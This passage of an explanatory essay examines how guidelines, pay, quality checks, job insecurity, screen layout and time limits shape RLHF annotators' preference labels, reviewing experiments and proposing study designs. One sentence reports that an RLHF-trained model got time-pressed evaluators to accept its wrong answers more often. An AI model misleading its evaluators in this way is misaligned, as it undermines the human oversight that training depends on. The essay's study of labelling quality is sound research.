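| Reworded the question | 9 | Small | Not statistically significant |

Training worked well within the same game. In a new game with a different look and different point values, people who had learned partial return still applied it, but people who had learned regret chose no differently from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect tiredness, because regret is harder to calculate and the people who learned it reported more trouble focusing. The control group was also already choosing largely in line with regret, which left less room for improvement.

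Rewording the question alone had a much weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards partial return. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third rule, based on how good the vehicle's prospects were at the end of the clip. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly shifted choices towards regret.

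The groups were small, and people who received training also saw a question worded to match it, so the training results include some effect of wording. The bigger limitation for RLHF is that the task didn't involve the participants' own values. The researchers had told them what a coin was worth, and they had little reason to care whether a toy vehicle was judged by its points or its decisions. The experiments are good evidence that people can learn a procedure and apply it, and an annotator could presumably learn to count factual errors in the same way. But the experiments don't test whether people can learn to reward an answer they find insulting. The two rules also differ mainly for sequences of actions, whereas most preference pairs for language models compare single answers.

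### Choosing what a machine should learn

Annotators might set aside both the guidelines and their own immediate preference, and choose the answer they think a machine should learn from. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, looked for this behaviour with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other accepts, both get their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

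The participants, recruited through Prolific, responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Some learned that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than a control group did, possibly because a fairer AI would make them better offers later. To test that explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment with 339 people and told another group that only other participants would face the AI. That group rejected low offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group did.

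Rejecting a low offer cost participants at most 15 cents, because they received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. Feeling watched may also explain why some people in the training groups behaved more fairly. In every round, those groups saw a picture of a webcam with a reminder that the AI was learning from them, while the control group saw neither.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments. The researchers also invited participants back to play again and told them that their responses would not train an AI this time. People who had previously trained one kept rejecting more low offers, which the researchers interpret as a new habit. If annotators form habits this way, an experienced annotator's own preferences may partly come from earlier annotation work.

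It isn't clear that participants were thinking about the AI's future behaviour. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), gives this some support. Some participants trained an AI that would respond to offers instead of making them. For those who would later make offers to it, accepting low offers would have earned them more during training and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. They rejected low offers anyway, and the researchers concluded that people were relying more on intuition than on calculation.

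In these experiments, people gave more weight to fairness and less to their own gain when they believed that an AI was learning from them. This doesn't show that they abandoned their own values, because rejecting an unfair offer expresses those values too. An annotator comparing two comments on a poem could face a similar choice. They might enjoy the flattering comment more if the poem were theirs, but still think that a chatbot used by millions of people should give honest criticism.

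Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer wants from annotators. Coyne's question for annotators with authority is whether the system should be able to produce an answer, which invites them to think about what a machine should do. If the developer wants to know what users enjoy, thinking that way makes the labels less accurate. Community Alignment asked annotators for their own opinions and told them that their input would help shape future AI-generated content. The ultimatum game experiments suggest that the second statement could have changed the opinions some annotators gave.

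### Which tasks, and how to find out

Guidelines probably influence annotators most when they describe recognisable features in detail, as the long hate-speech guidelines did, or set rules that annotators can learn to calculate. If the instructions offer only a broad word such as "harmless" or "quality", annotators' own views probably decide most of the pairs that aren't obvious. When the guidelines favour both answers, annotators have to use their own judgement even if they would rather follow the instructions.

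Annotators' behavior is hardest to predict on moral and political questions, where they are likely to care most about the answers and to have opinions about what a chatbot should say to other people. None of the experiments measured how often annotators obeyed guidelines they were known to disagree with.

A direct test would need to measure three things for each pair: which answer the guidelines favour, which one the annotator would like to receive, and which one the annotator thinks a chatbot should give people. Because each pair has only two answers, at least two of these must coincide, so a test can separate all three only by using a mixture of pairs. In the table, A is always the answer that the guidelines favour.

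| Example | Guidelines | Annotator would like | Annotator thinks a chatbot should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct date (A) or a wrong one (B) | A | A | A |
| Honest criticism (A) or flattery (B) of the annotator's own poem | A | B | A |
| A crude joke that the guidelines allow (A) or a tame one (B) | A | A | B |
| Medical advice with a long warning (A) or without it (B), for an annotator who finds such warnings patronising | A | B | B |

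An annotator who follows the guidelines always chooses A. One who chooses by personal preference picks B in the second and fourth rows, and one who chooses by what they think a chatbot should say picks B in the third and fourth.

The test itself could run as follows:

1. Before seeing any guidelines, annotators judge several hundred pairs by which answer they would like to receive, and then by which one a chatbot should give. They do it again some weeks later. The researchers keep only the pairs on which a person's judgements stayed the same.
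2. A separate panel reads the guidelines and decides which answer they favour. The researchers drop any pair on which the panel isn't unanimous, which should remove most cases where the guidelines conflict.
3. The researchers randomly assign annotators to receive the full guidelines, a short definition or no guidelines. Within each group, half learn that their labels will train a model and half that the labels are only for research. Both statements can be true if the researchers train a model on the first half's labels alone.
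4. Everyone judges their own conflict pairs, mixed with pairs on which there is no conflict.

The group without guidelines is necessary because people sometimes change their minds or click the wrong button. Suppose its members choose A on 10% of their conflict pairs, and people with the full guidelines do so on 60%. If annotators who obey make no mistakes, and the rest behave like the group without guidelines, then 0.60 = c + (1 − c) × 0.10, where c is the share of annotators who obey, and c is about 0.56. Four hundred independent judgements would measure the 60% to within about five percentage points. In practice, the researchers would need more, because judgements by the same person aren't independent.

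Some participants should be people who have never trained an AI, in case experienced annotators have already formed habits. The first round should also leave out gold questions, since they give annotators a separate reason to obey. Half the annotators could record which guideline they applied to each pair, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* proposes. An annotator who names the right guideline and still chooses B has probably chosen not to follow it, while one who names the wrong guideline may have misunderstood the instructions. Only half should do this, because naming a guideline every time could make people more obedient.

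## Do pay, checks and job insecurity change the judgement?

Paid annotators have a financial reason to follow the guidelines, because a vendor can withhold pay or stop sending work to people whose answers it rejects. Money can affect how many comparisons they make, how carefully they make them, and which answer they choose. Only the last of these effects would change the preferences recorded in the dataset.

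How many comparisons annotators make, and how carefully, still matters. Someone who makes ten times as many comparisons as a colleague has about ten times the influence on the reward model. Careless choices make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose 80% of annotators would prefer answer A after reading both answers properly, but all annotators pick at random a quarter of the time. A then gets 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5% of the choices, and the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 1.39 to 0.97, though A still wins. Pressure to choose B is more serious because it could make B win.

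### More work, better work

In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. The tasks included putting images in order and finding words in a jumble of letters (Andersen and Lau, 2018, *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*). Mason and Watts thought that people judged the value of their work by the pay on offer, so those who earned more also felt they deserved more and tried no harder. However, a quota system got better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

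Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen incentive schemes in 2011 and found little difference in the quality of the work. Four of the schemes tied pay to performance, rewarding good work or punishing bad work, with quality measured either objectively or by agreement with other workers. Of these four, only the one that punished workers for disagreeing with others differed significantly from ordinary pay, according to *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015).

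This result is a problem for anyone collecting preferences, because on matters of taste, a worker whose pay depends on matching the others does best by predicting what most people like. Someone who prefers a less popular answer has to hide that preference or lose money. The incentive works better when a question has a right answer that most people can find, because the worker will then try to find it too.

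Ho and colleagues ran larger tests on Mechanical Turk. The base payment was $0.50 unless the table shows otherwise. In the main task, people looked for 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had inserted into an article.

| Task | People | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 in six groups | $1 bonus for finding 75% of the mistakes that others found | 1.3 more mistakes found |
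| Proofreading | Same experiment | $1 extra for everyone | 1.3 more |
| Proofreading | Same experiment | Guaranteed base pay for finding one mistake | 1.5 fewer |
| Proofreading | 451 | Size of the bonus, from 5 cents to $1 | 1.4 more for each extra dollar |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited | $1 bonus for getting 80% right | Better than no bonus, and better than a flat $1.50 |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | $1 bonus for getting 90% of words right | No significant difference |
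| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | $1 bonus at one of three accuracy levels | No significant difference |

Bonuses helped when they were large enough to notice and when extra effort improved the work. People who spent longer proofreading found more mistakes, but people who spent longer on transcriptions were no more accurate. Ho and colleagues think these two conditions explain much of the disagreement among earlier studies. Shaw and colleagues offered a bonus of only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. In Mason and Watts's experiments, the instructions may already have given people an idea of how good their work had to be, so that higher pay gave them no reason to do more.

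Of these experiments, the guarantee comes closest to testing job insecurity. On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject work, which costs the worker the payment and damages their approval rating. People who knew that finding one spelling mistake was enough to get paid found fewer mistakes, which suggests that the others were working partly out of fear of rejection. Uncertainty about the standard may have had a similar effect. People offered a bonus for finding 25% of the mistakes that others found needed at most five, but they found 1.9 more on average than people whose stated target was five. Insecurity and vague standards can therefore make people work harder, at least for a few minutes on a task where everyone knows what a mistake is.

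Explaining the task better may be cheaper than paying a bonus. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomly assigned 307 people to label images under clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. Some could also earn £3 for accuracy on top of the basic £4.50. Clear rules raised accuracy by 14% compared with the vague standard, while the bonus raised it by only 3%. The group with both clear rules and the bonus was the most accurate, but it took 32% longer per image than the fastest group, which had neither.

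All these tasks had right answers. Some parts of comparing two chatbot answers do too, and a bonus might persuade an annotator to check a date or run some code. But more effort doesn't make a preference for a warmer letter of condolence more correct.

### When there is no right answer

Andersen and Lau raised the same doubt about political research, where participants are supposed to behave as they normally would and their choices can't be marked right or wrong. They paid 364 people $2, $4, $6 or $8 to follow a simulated election campaign for up to an hour, read about the candidates and vote. The share voting for the Democratic candidate for executive office was 66.0%, 66.7%, 62.6% and 68.1% respectively. The votes for the House of Representatives didn't differ significantly either. Lower-paid people were more confident about their House vote, but Andersen and Lau tested so many measures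 that they expected a few differences by chance.

This study is better evidence about preferences than a spelling test, and it gives no sign that the amount of pay changes them. But it had only about 100 people at each pay rate, so two groups would have to differ by around 13 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, and the study could have missed a fairly large effect. Many participants could also choose by party, whereas few people have a settled loyalty to one style of chatbot answer. And nobody's pay depended on choosing a particular candidate, so the study didn't test the pressure that a gold question creates.

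Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, came closer to testing that pressure. They repeated five well-known political experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. They also offered some people money to answer that way. The money made a detectable difference in some cases, but not when they combined all the experiments.

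One possible reason is that people weren't paying attention. In *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention* (2019), Gaurav Sood points out that telling people the hypothesis often did little to increase the share who could identify it afterwards. The payment was also small; he puts it at 25 cents. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth signalled the response they wanted in 11 standard tasks and estimated that such signals could typically shift results by about 0.13 standard deviations. That is about 6.5 percentage points for a choice that would otherwise split evenly.

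These studies suggest that paid participants don't automatically say what the person paying them wants to hear. But the participants had little to lose and little time to learn what anyone wanted. A vendor's annotator may get corrections for weeks and have much more to lose. Of the American data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

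### What a failed check has to cost

Suppose an annotator earns $1 for each comparison. A careful comparison takes six minutes and a hasty one takes two, so careful work earns $10 an hour and hasty work earns $30. The vendor checks 5% of the comparisons against approved answers, and hasty answers fail 30% of those checks. For now, assume that careful answers always pass.

In an hour, a hasty annotator completes 30 comparisons. The vendor checks 1.5 of them on average, and 0.45 fail. If each failure costs the annotator F dollars, haste stops paying when

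30 − 0.45F = 10

or F = $44.44. A vendor that only refused to pay for failed comparisons could never reach this figure. Even if it checked every answer, a hasty annotator would lose $9 an hour and still earn $21. The threat of losing the job works much better. At $10 an hour, $44.44 is less than four and a half hours of careful work, so anyone who expected the job to last another week would lose far more by being dismissed.

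The same check rewards annotators for guessing the approved answer. Suppose someone reads carefully and prefers B, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the approved answer is A. If the vendor checks this pair, choosing B will fail 80% of the time and choosing A only 20%. Choosing A therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × $44.44 = $1.33, which is more than the annotator earns for making the comparison. If failing a check means losing a week's pay of $400, choosing A saves an average of $12.

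The table compares four annotators when each failure costs $44.44. It assumes that the vendor has approved answers even for questions of taste.

| Annotator | Comparisons per hour | Failed checks per hour | Average hourly earnings after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and sincere, always agrees with the approved answer | 10 | 0 | $10.00 |
| Hasty | 30 | 0.45 | $10.00 |
| Careful and sincere, disagrees with 30% of approved answers | 10 | 0.15 | $3.33 |
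| Careful, guesses the approved answer correctly 95% of the time | 10 | 0.025 | $8.89 |

A penalty just large enough to make rushing unprofitable therefore costs a careful annotator who disagrees with the vendor two-thirds of their income. That annotator would earn more by rushing, or by learning what the vendor approves of. The check works as it should if the developer wants annotators to copy its judgement, but a developer that wants to know what annotators like is paying them to hide it.

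The amounts are invented, and annotators may be unwilling to answer dishonestly for $1.33. They may also not know which answer the vendor prefers, in which case guessing gains them nothing. The incentive is strongest when annotators have learned from feedback which answers the vendor prefers.

### Gold questions that test attention

A developer can reduce the problem by checking only pairs on which nearly all careful people would agree. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends something close to this. Under its contract, annotators receive a base payment, plus a bonus if they do well enough on hidden gold questions. These questions should have clear answers, because a wrong answer to a close question reveals little about effort. They should also look like the rest of the work, so that annotators can't spot them and be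 careful only on those.

To find such questions cheaply, the researchers selected the pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident. On most of the six datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time for the most confident tenth of pairs. They suggest that human experts could then review the selected pairs. Without that review, annotators would earn their bonus by agreeing with the earlier reward model, even where it was confident and wrong.

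In the test, 90 people from Prolific chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Everyone received £1 and could earn another £0.50 by getting both gold questions right. Half saw gold questions that looked like ordinary pairs, while the other half saw the same gold questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

People who passed the ordinary-looking questions got 92.2% of the other seven pairs right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions therefore seem somewhat better at identifying careful annotators, although each group had only 45 people. The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everybody could earn it.

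The other seven pairs were also supposed to have clear answers, which the researchers took from the dataset's existing labels. In one pair, both responses gave advice on using a political opponent's secrets to shame them in a debate, and a thoughtful annotator could have picked either as the safer one. If even pairs selected for their clarity can be arguable, a vendor will probably penalise some sincere choices.

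The two recommendations also conflict somewhat. If gold questions are always easy, experienced annotators may notice and concentrate on the easy pairs. They would then face little financial pressure to conform on contested pairs, but would also have little reason to read them properly.

*How Humans Help LLMs*, a companion paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves instead of whether they agree with an expert. An annotator with unusual but stable tastes should do well on such a check. The check is less fair to people who find two answers nearly equal and choose differently the second time, and it wouldn't catch someone who consistently applied a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer.

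Both papers also examine how many checks a developer needs before a contract works almost as well as seeing annotators' effort directly. Adding checks helps less than one might expect because annotators adjust to them. If careful work would almost certainly earn an all-or-nothing bonus, an annotator can take less care and still be likely to pass. In the companion paper's model, the developer's loss from not seeing effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with n checks and an all-or-nothing bonus, but in proportion to 1/n if pay rises steadily with measured quality. Going from 10 checks to 1,000 would cut the loss by a factor of about 17 with the bonus and 100 with steadily rising pay.

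These results concern effort, since annotators in the companion paper's model either judge a pair properly or pick at random. The model leaves out annotators who read carefully and prefer B but choose A because it is more likely to pass the check. A contract that is nearly ideal in the model could therefore still produce labels that misrepresent what annotators think.

### Using AI, or not trying at all

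Annotators who want to work faster can now ask a language model to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for doing this. He spoke to three contractors, and according to internal documents he obtained, some of the projects involved more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that people got caught "all the time". Another admitted using AI and showed him what they said was a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work. The second contractor said they had needed a little help and felt no joy in the job.

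Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models on projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. The article doesn't show how common the practice is, because the contractors could only describe what they had seen.

Detecting AI use depends largely on human judgement. According to one of the documents, reviewers should judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work and not use AI detectors, because these are unreliable. Warning signs included repetitive wording, certain punctuation and finishing very quickly. Reviewers weren't supposed to tell contractors what had made them suspicious, in case that helped contractors hide their AI use. Withholding the reasons makes sense as a way to catch people, but it also makes it hard for an innocent contractor to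 answer the accusation.

Most of these signs come from written work, such as critiques of an answer, and a choice between A and B includes no writing to examine. An annotator who uses a model may not fail many gold questions either, since a capable model can usually recognise the better answer when the difference is clear. Suppose this annotator takes one minute per comparison and fails 10% of the checks. At $1 a comparison, they make $60 and fail 0.3 checks an hour, so each failure would have to cost them about $167 before careful work paid as well. The labels might be accurate and highly consistent, but they would record the model's preferences as if they were a person's.

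A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Deliberately reversing choices lowers the preferred answer's share twice as much as making the same number of choices at random. If 80% of sincere choices favour A and 10% of all choices are deliberately reversed, A's share falls to 74%, as it would if 20% were random. Gold questions are good at catching people who always pick the worst answer. If 5% of comparisons are gold questions, someone who makes 100 comparisons has a 99.4% chance of facing at least one, and a person who does this every time should fail nearly all of those they face.

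### The same pairs under different contracts

To find out whether contracts change annotators' preferences, researchers would have to give similar annotators the same pairs of responses and randomly assign their pay and job security. They should recruit everyone before assigning the contracts, as Ho and colleagues did for the image task, so that better offers don't attract different people.

Everybody would start with guaranteed hourly pay and no checks. They would judge several hundred pairs of answers twice, a few weeks apart, to establish which of their preferences were stable. Some pairs would differ in factual accuracy, to measure how carefully people judged. Others would differ only in style, such as a short answer and a detailed one that were equally correct, to measure people's taste.

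The researchers would then assign each person to either hourly pay or pay per comparison, and to either a contract guaranteed for two months or one that depended each week on passing gold questions, making four groups. The rates should give a careful annotator about the same income in every group. Otherwise the researchers couldn't separate the effect of how people are paid from the effect of how much they are paid.

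The gold questions should include matters of style. For half the people in each group, the approved answer would always be the shorter one, and for the other half the more detailed one. If insecurity only makes people careless, both halves should choose more randomly, but if it makes them follow the vendor's taste, the first half should shift toward shorter answers and the second toward more detailed ones. Annotators with guaranteed contracts would see the same feedback on gold questions but lose nothing by failing them. Comparing them with the insecure groups would show how much of any shift came from fear of losing the job and how much from learning what the vendor wanted.

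The researchers would need roughly 1,570 independent judgements in each half-group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55%. They should also tell everyone beforehand that some contracts may end early, and after the study they could compensate people who lost work.

In a final round, all the annotators would go back to guaranteed pay without checks and judge the original pairs again. Those who returned to their first choices had probably been hiding their preferences to keep the work. For those who kept choosing what the vendor had approved, the job may have changed their preferences, or at least their habits.

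## Do the interface, time limits and repetition change the preference?

Even annotators with secure pay and no gold questions to worry about have to answer on a particular screen, in a particular order and within the time the project allows. Survey researchers expect all three to affect answers. Several experiments have tested these effects on annotators, but few used preference pairs.

### Scoring answers and choosing between them

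A developer can ask annotators to choose the better of two answers or to score one answer at a time. If people have settled preferences, they should give the higher score to the answer they would choose. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Paid annotators from Mechanical Turk either scored single answers from 1 to 7 or compared two answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three people's judgements in each format.

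| | Chose answer 1 | Chose answer 2 | Chose "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored answer 1 higher | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Scored answer 2 higher | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Scored both the same | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of the pairs, since they gave the same result for only 40.6%. In most of the disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners for 14.2% of the pairs. When both gave a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

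Much of this disagreement may have nothing to do with the format, because 13 people gave the scores and a different 13 made the choices. The researchers also compared one person's choices with the combined choices of three others in the same format, counting half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The comparison isn't exact, because the 63.1% figure combines three people's judgements on both sides, which should remove some noise. That reduction in noise could be hiding a real effect of the format, but the effect must be much smaller than 60%.

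Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for two answers shown side by side. These disagreed with the scores for single answers 58% of the time, so asking for a number rather than a choice can't be the only cause. Seeing a second answer may change what people notice about the first. In one example, people making choices preferred an answer because it was dense and found the other dull, while people giving scores marked the dense answer down. The paper's abstract says dense answers tended to get higher scores, so it isn't clear which format favours them. The pairs that produced disagreement also tended to have closer scores, as one would expect if people are less certain about near ties.

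The format can also affect which model looks better. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When human evaluators made choices, the choice-trained model's picks beat a reference model 45.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the score-trained model's picks. When the evaluators gave scores, the choice-trained model's win rate was 0.7 percentage points lower than the score-trained model's. With only 553 test prompts, that gap is too small to mean much, so the advantage seems to have disappeared rather than reversed.

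### Screens, order and suggested answers

Screen layout can change how people label data even when the questions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people from Prolific to one of five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions and decided whether each tweet contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither.

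| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

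People applied both labels least often when the questions shared a screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this is the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. Someone who has ticked one box may feel they have finished with the tweet, whereas a separate screen makes them consider the second question.

The order of the questions had smaller, inconsistent effects. In a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues describe, people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share they called offensive hardly changed (35.4% and 33.8%).

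These experiments are strong evidence that layout matters, because people were randomly assigned to screens. They are weaker evidence about preference pairs, because a person can apply fewer labels by leaving boxes empty, while choosing between two answers always takes one click. The nearest equivalent in RLHF would be asking which answer is more truthful and which is more harmless, either on one screen or on two.

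Eckman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Beck's group, which found that labels also depend on the order in which annotators see the items. Survey researchers distinguish assimilation, where a judgement moves towards the previous one, from contrast, where it moves away. Eckman and colleagues recommend giving each annotator a different random order, which stops these effects from always favouring the same answers but doesn't remove them.

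Some projects save time by showing annotators an AI model's label and asking whether it is right. In a 2026 experiment by the same group, annotators read a table of a company's carbon emissions along with an AI's reading of it. Eckman and colleagues use the experiment to warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In the example they show, the table lists 533 but the AI suggests 523, a mistake an annotator can catch by looking at the table. If the AI suggested which of two letters of condolence was better, annotators would have nothing to check it against, so the suggestion might have more influence.

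### Time limits

Time limits probably most affect how accurately annotators judge answers, since checking a fact takes longer than noticing that an answer is well written. In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, people working under time limits accepted a model's wrong answers more often after it was trained with RLHF. This is worrying for developers who give annotators five minutes per task, a limit some of the American data workers described. But the researchers didn't compare short time limits with long ones, so the study doesn't show how many of the mistakes people would have caught with more time.

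The effect of time limits on annotators' preferences is harder to predict. A hurried annotator might favour short answers because they are quicker to read, or long ones because they look thorough. Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to set realistic times and review the work of unusually fast annotators. However, speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness when one answer is obviously better.

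### What annotators believe about the model

An annotator may prefer cautious behaviour from a system they consider unreliable and bolder behaviour from one they trust. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) with videos of a simulated self-driving car. They randomly assigned people to see an introductory video of the car driving well, one of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed the car driving legally on the same route, once faster and once more cautiously.

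People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would have the stronger preference for caution about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video.

The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and only the answers they were extremely confident about. The researchers applied this confidence filter after showing the videos, so some of the difference could come from which answers people felt sure of rather than which driving they preferred.

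Dandekar and colleagues think annotators should consider what a system can do. For example, a short cut along a cliff is good for a perfect driver but bad for one who makes mistakes. In their computer simulation, an agent that moved at random half the time did better when its training labels were based on that error rate than when they were based on perfect control (average scores of −7.36 and −8.45). Labels based on the agent's true error rate gave the best result at three of the four rates they tried.

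This matters less for a chatbot's answer, because the answer is already complete when the annotator reads it. But an annotator who has heard that a model invents references might penalise a correct one without checking. Contractors like Katya, who don't know whose model they are judging, have to base their expectations on the answers they have seen so far. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators a representative sample of the system's current behaviour, and warn that a selective sample could steer their choices.

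### Asking the same person again

None of these experiments shows how often the same person would judge differently if nothing had changed. Without that rate, it's impossible to say how much of a difference in judgements between two screens is due to the screens.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in two existing datasets. In PRISM, participants scored chatbot answers on a slider. In *PluriHarms*, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), 100 people from Prolific scored the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They chose 15 because it was roughly one standard deviation of the differences they saw.

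By this measure, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few unreliable annotators.

Both figures probably overstate the problem. PRISM reports that only 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 56.4%. The median seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, described in an appendix, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. PRISM's 1,500 participants had up to six conversations each, and each opening question received up to four answers, which make six pairs, so there could be as many as 54,000 pairs with the same question and different answers. If the larger pool consists mainly of such pairs, the 56.4% mostly reflects people giving different scores to different answers, as PRISM had asked them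 to. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical answers.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It is based on 673 observations of seven pairs of prompts, but in four of those pairs the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher harm score. For example, people scored a request for pupils' personal details 22.7 points higher on average than a question about how a school records grades. Such a difference counts towards the 36.7% even though it reflects a sensible judgement. When Ghafouri and colleagues accounted for the expected differences, they classed 11.6% of the observations as strongly inconsistent.

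The other three pairs made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of these cases, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. These pairs are better evidence that wording affects judgements of harm. But nobody scored exactly the same prompt twice, so some of these people might have given two different scores even if the wording had stayed the same.

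### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people were asked the same political question at different times, many gave answers that were only weakly related. They apparently answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically.

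The idea of a constructed preference, which people form while answering, comes from psychologists such as Paul Slovic. A person may choose A over B but score B higher, because the two questions bring different considerations to mind. Bansal and colleagues looked for such reversals, but they used different people for each format, so they can't show that anyone's preference reversed.

Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate both ideas with cases from PRISM in which one person scored the same answer from the same model differently. One person typed "Hello" and got a greeting and an offer of help, which they scored 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude because they can't think of a preference that would explain scores across the whole scale. Another person asked whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored the chatbot's neutral reply 87 one time and 54 another.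 The researchers call this a constructed preference because the reply could seem balanced or evasive.

| Classification | Cases | Average gap between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 |
| Measurement artifact, such as not reading the answer | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 |

These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers also classified the cases partly by subject. They counted all 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks or similar phrases as non-attitudes because they thought nobody could have a stable preference about them. This classification is plausible, but it isn't independent evidence of what people were thinking.

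The distinction still matters in practice. If people have no view about greetings, the developer should stop asking about them or discard the results. If people are torn between balance and evasiveness, the developer can ask about each separately. Confusion over a greeting is also fairly harmless in a preference pair, where the annotator could declare a tie if the screen allowed it. Both datasets use individual people's scores, so they don't show how often annotators would reverse a choice between two answers.

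### Does removing inconsistent people change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To identify those annotators, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the variation in each person's scores within a theme to the variation across random prompts. They then repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

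The appendix reports 17 flips (11.3% of 150 prompts) when the panels included only the more consistent half of the annotators. Another 11 prompts flipped with only the less consistent half, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two. The researchers don't compare these results with a random half of the annotators, which would also flip some close verdicts.

The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from plainly innocent to plainly dangerous, and chose mostly borderline ones. Someone who gives 20 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a plan for stalking could be a very careful judge, but their scores would vary more within that theme than those of someone who gives almost every privacy prompt a score near 100. This might explain why the "consistent" half scored prompts about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues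 instead interpret the gap as a sign that inconsistency makes judgements of harm more permissive.

Whatever the measure captures, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological traits explained almost none of its variation among 97 annotators. Hiring from particular groups therefore wouldn't help a developer avoid the people the measure identifies.

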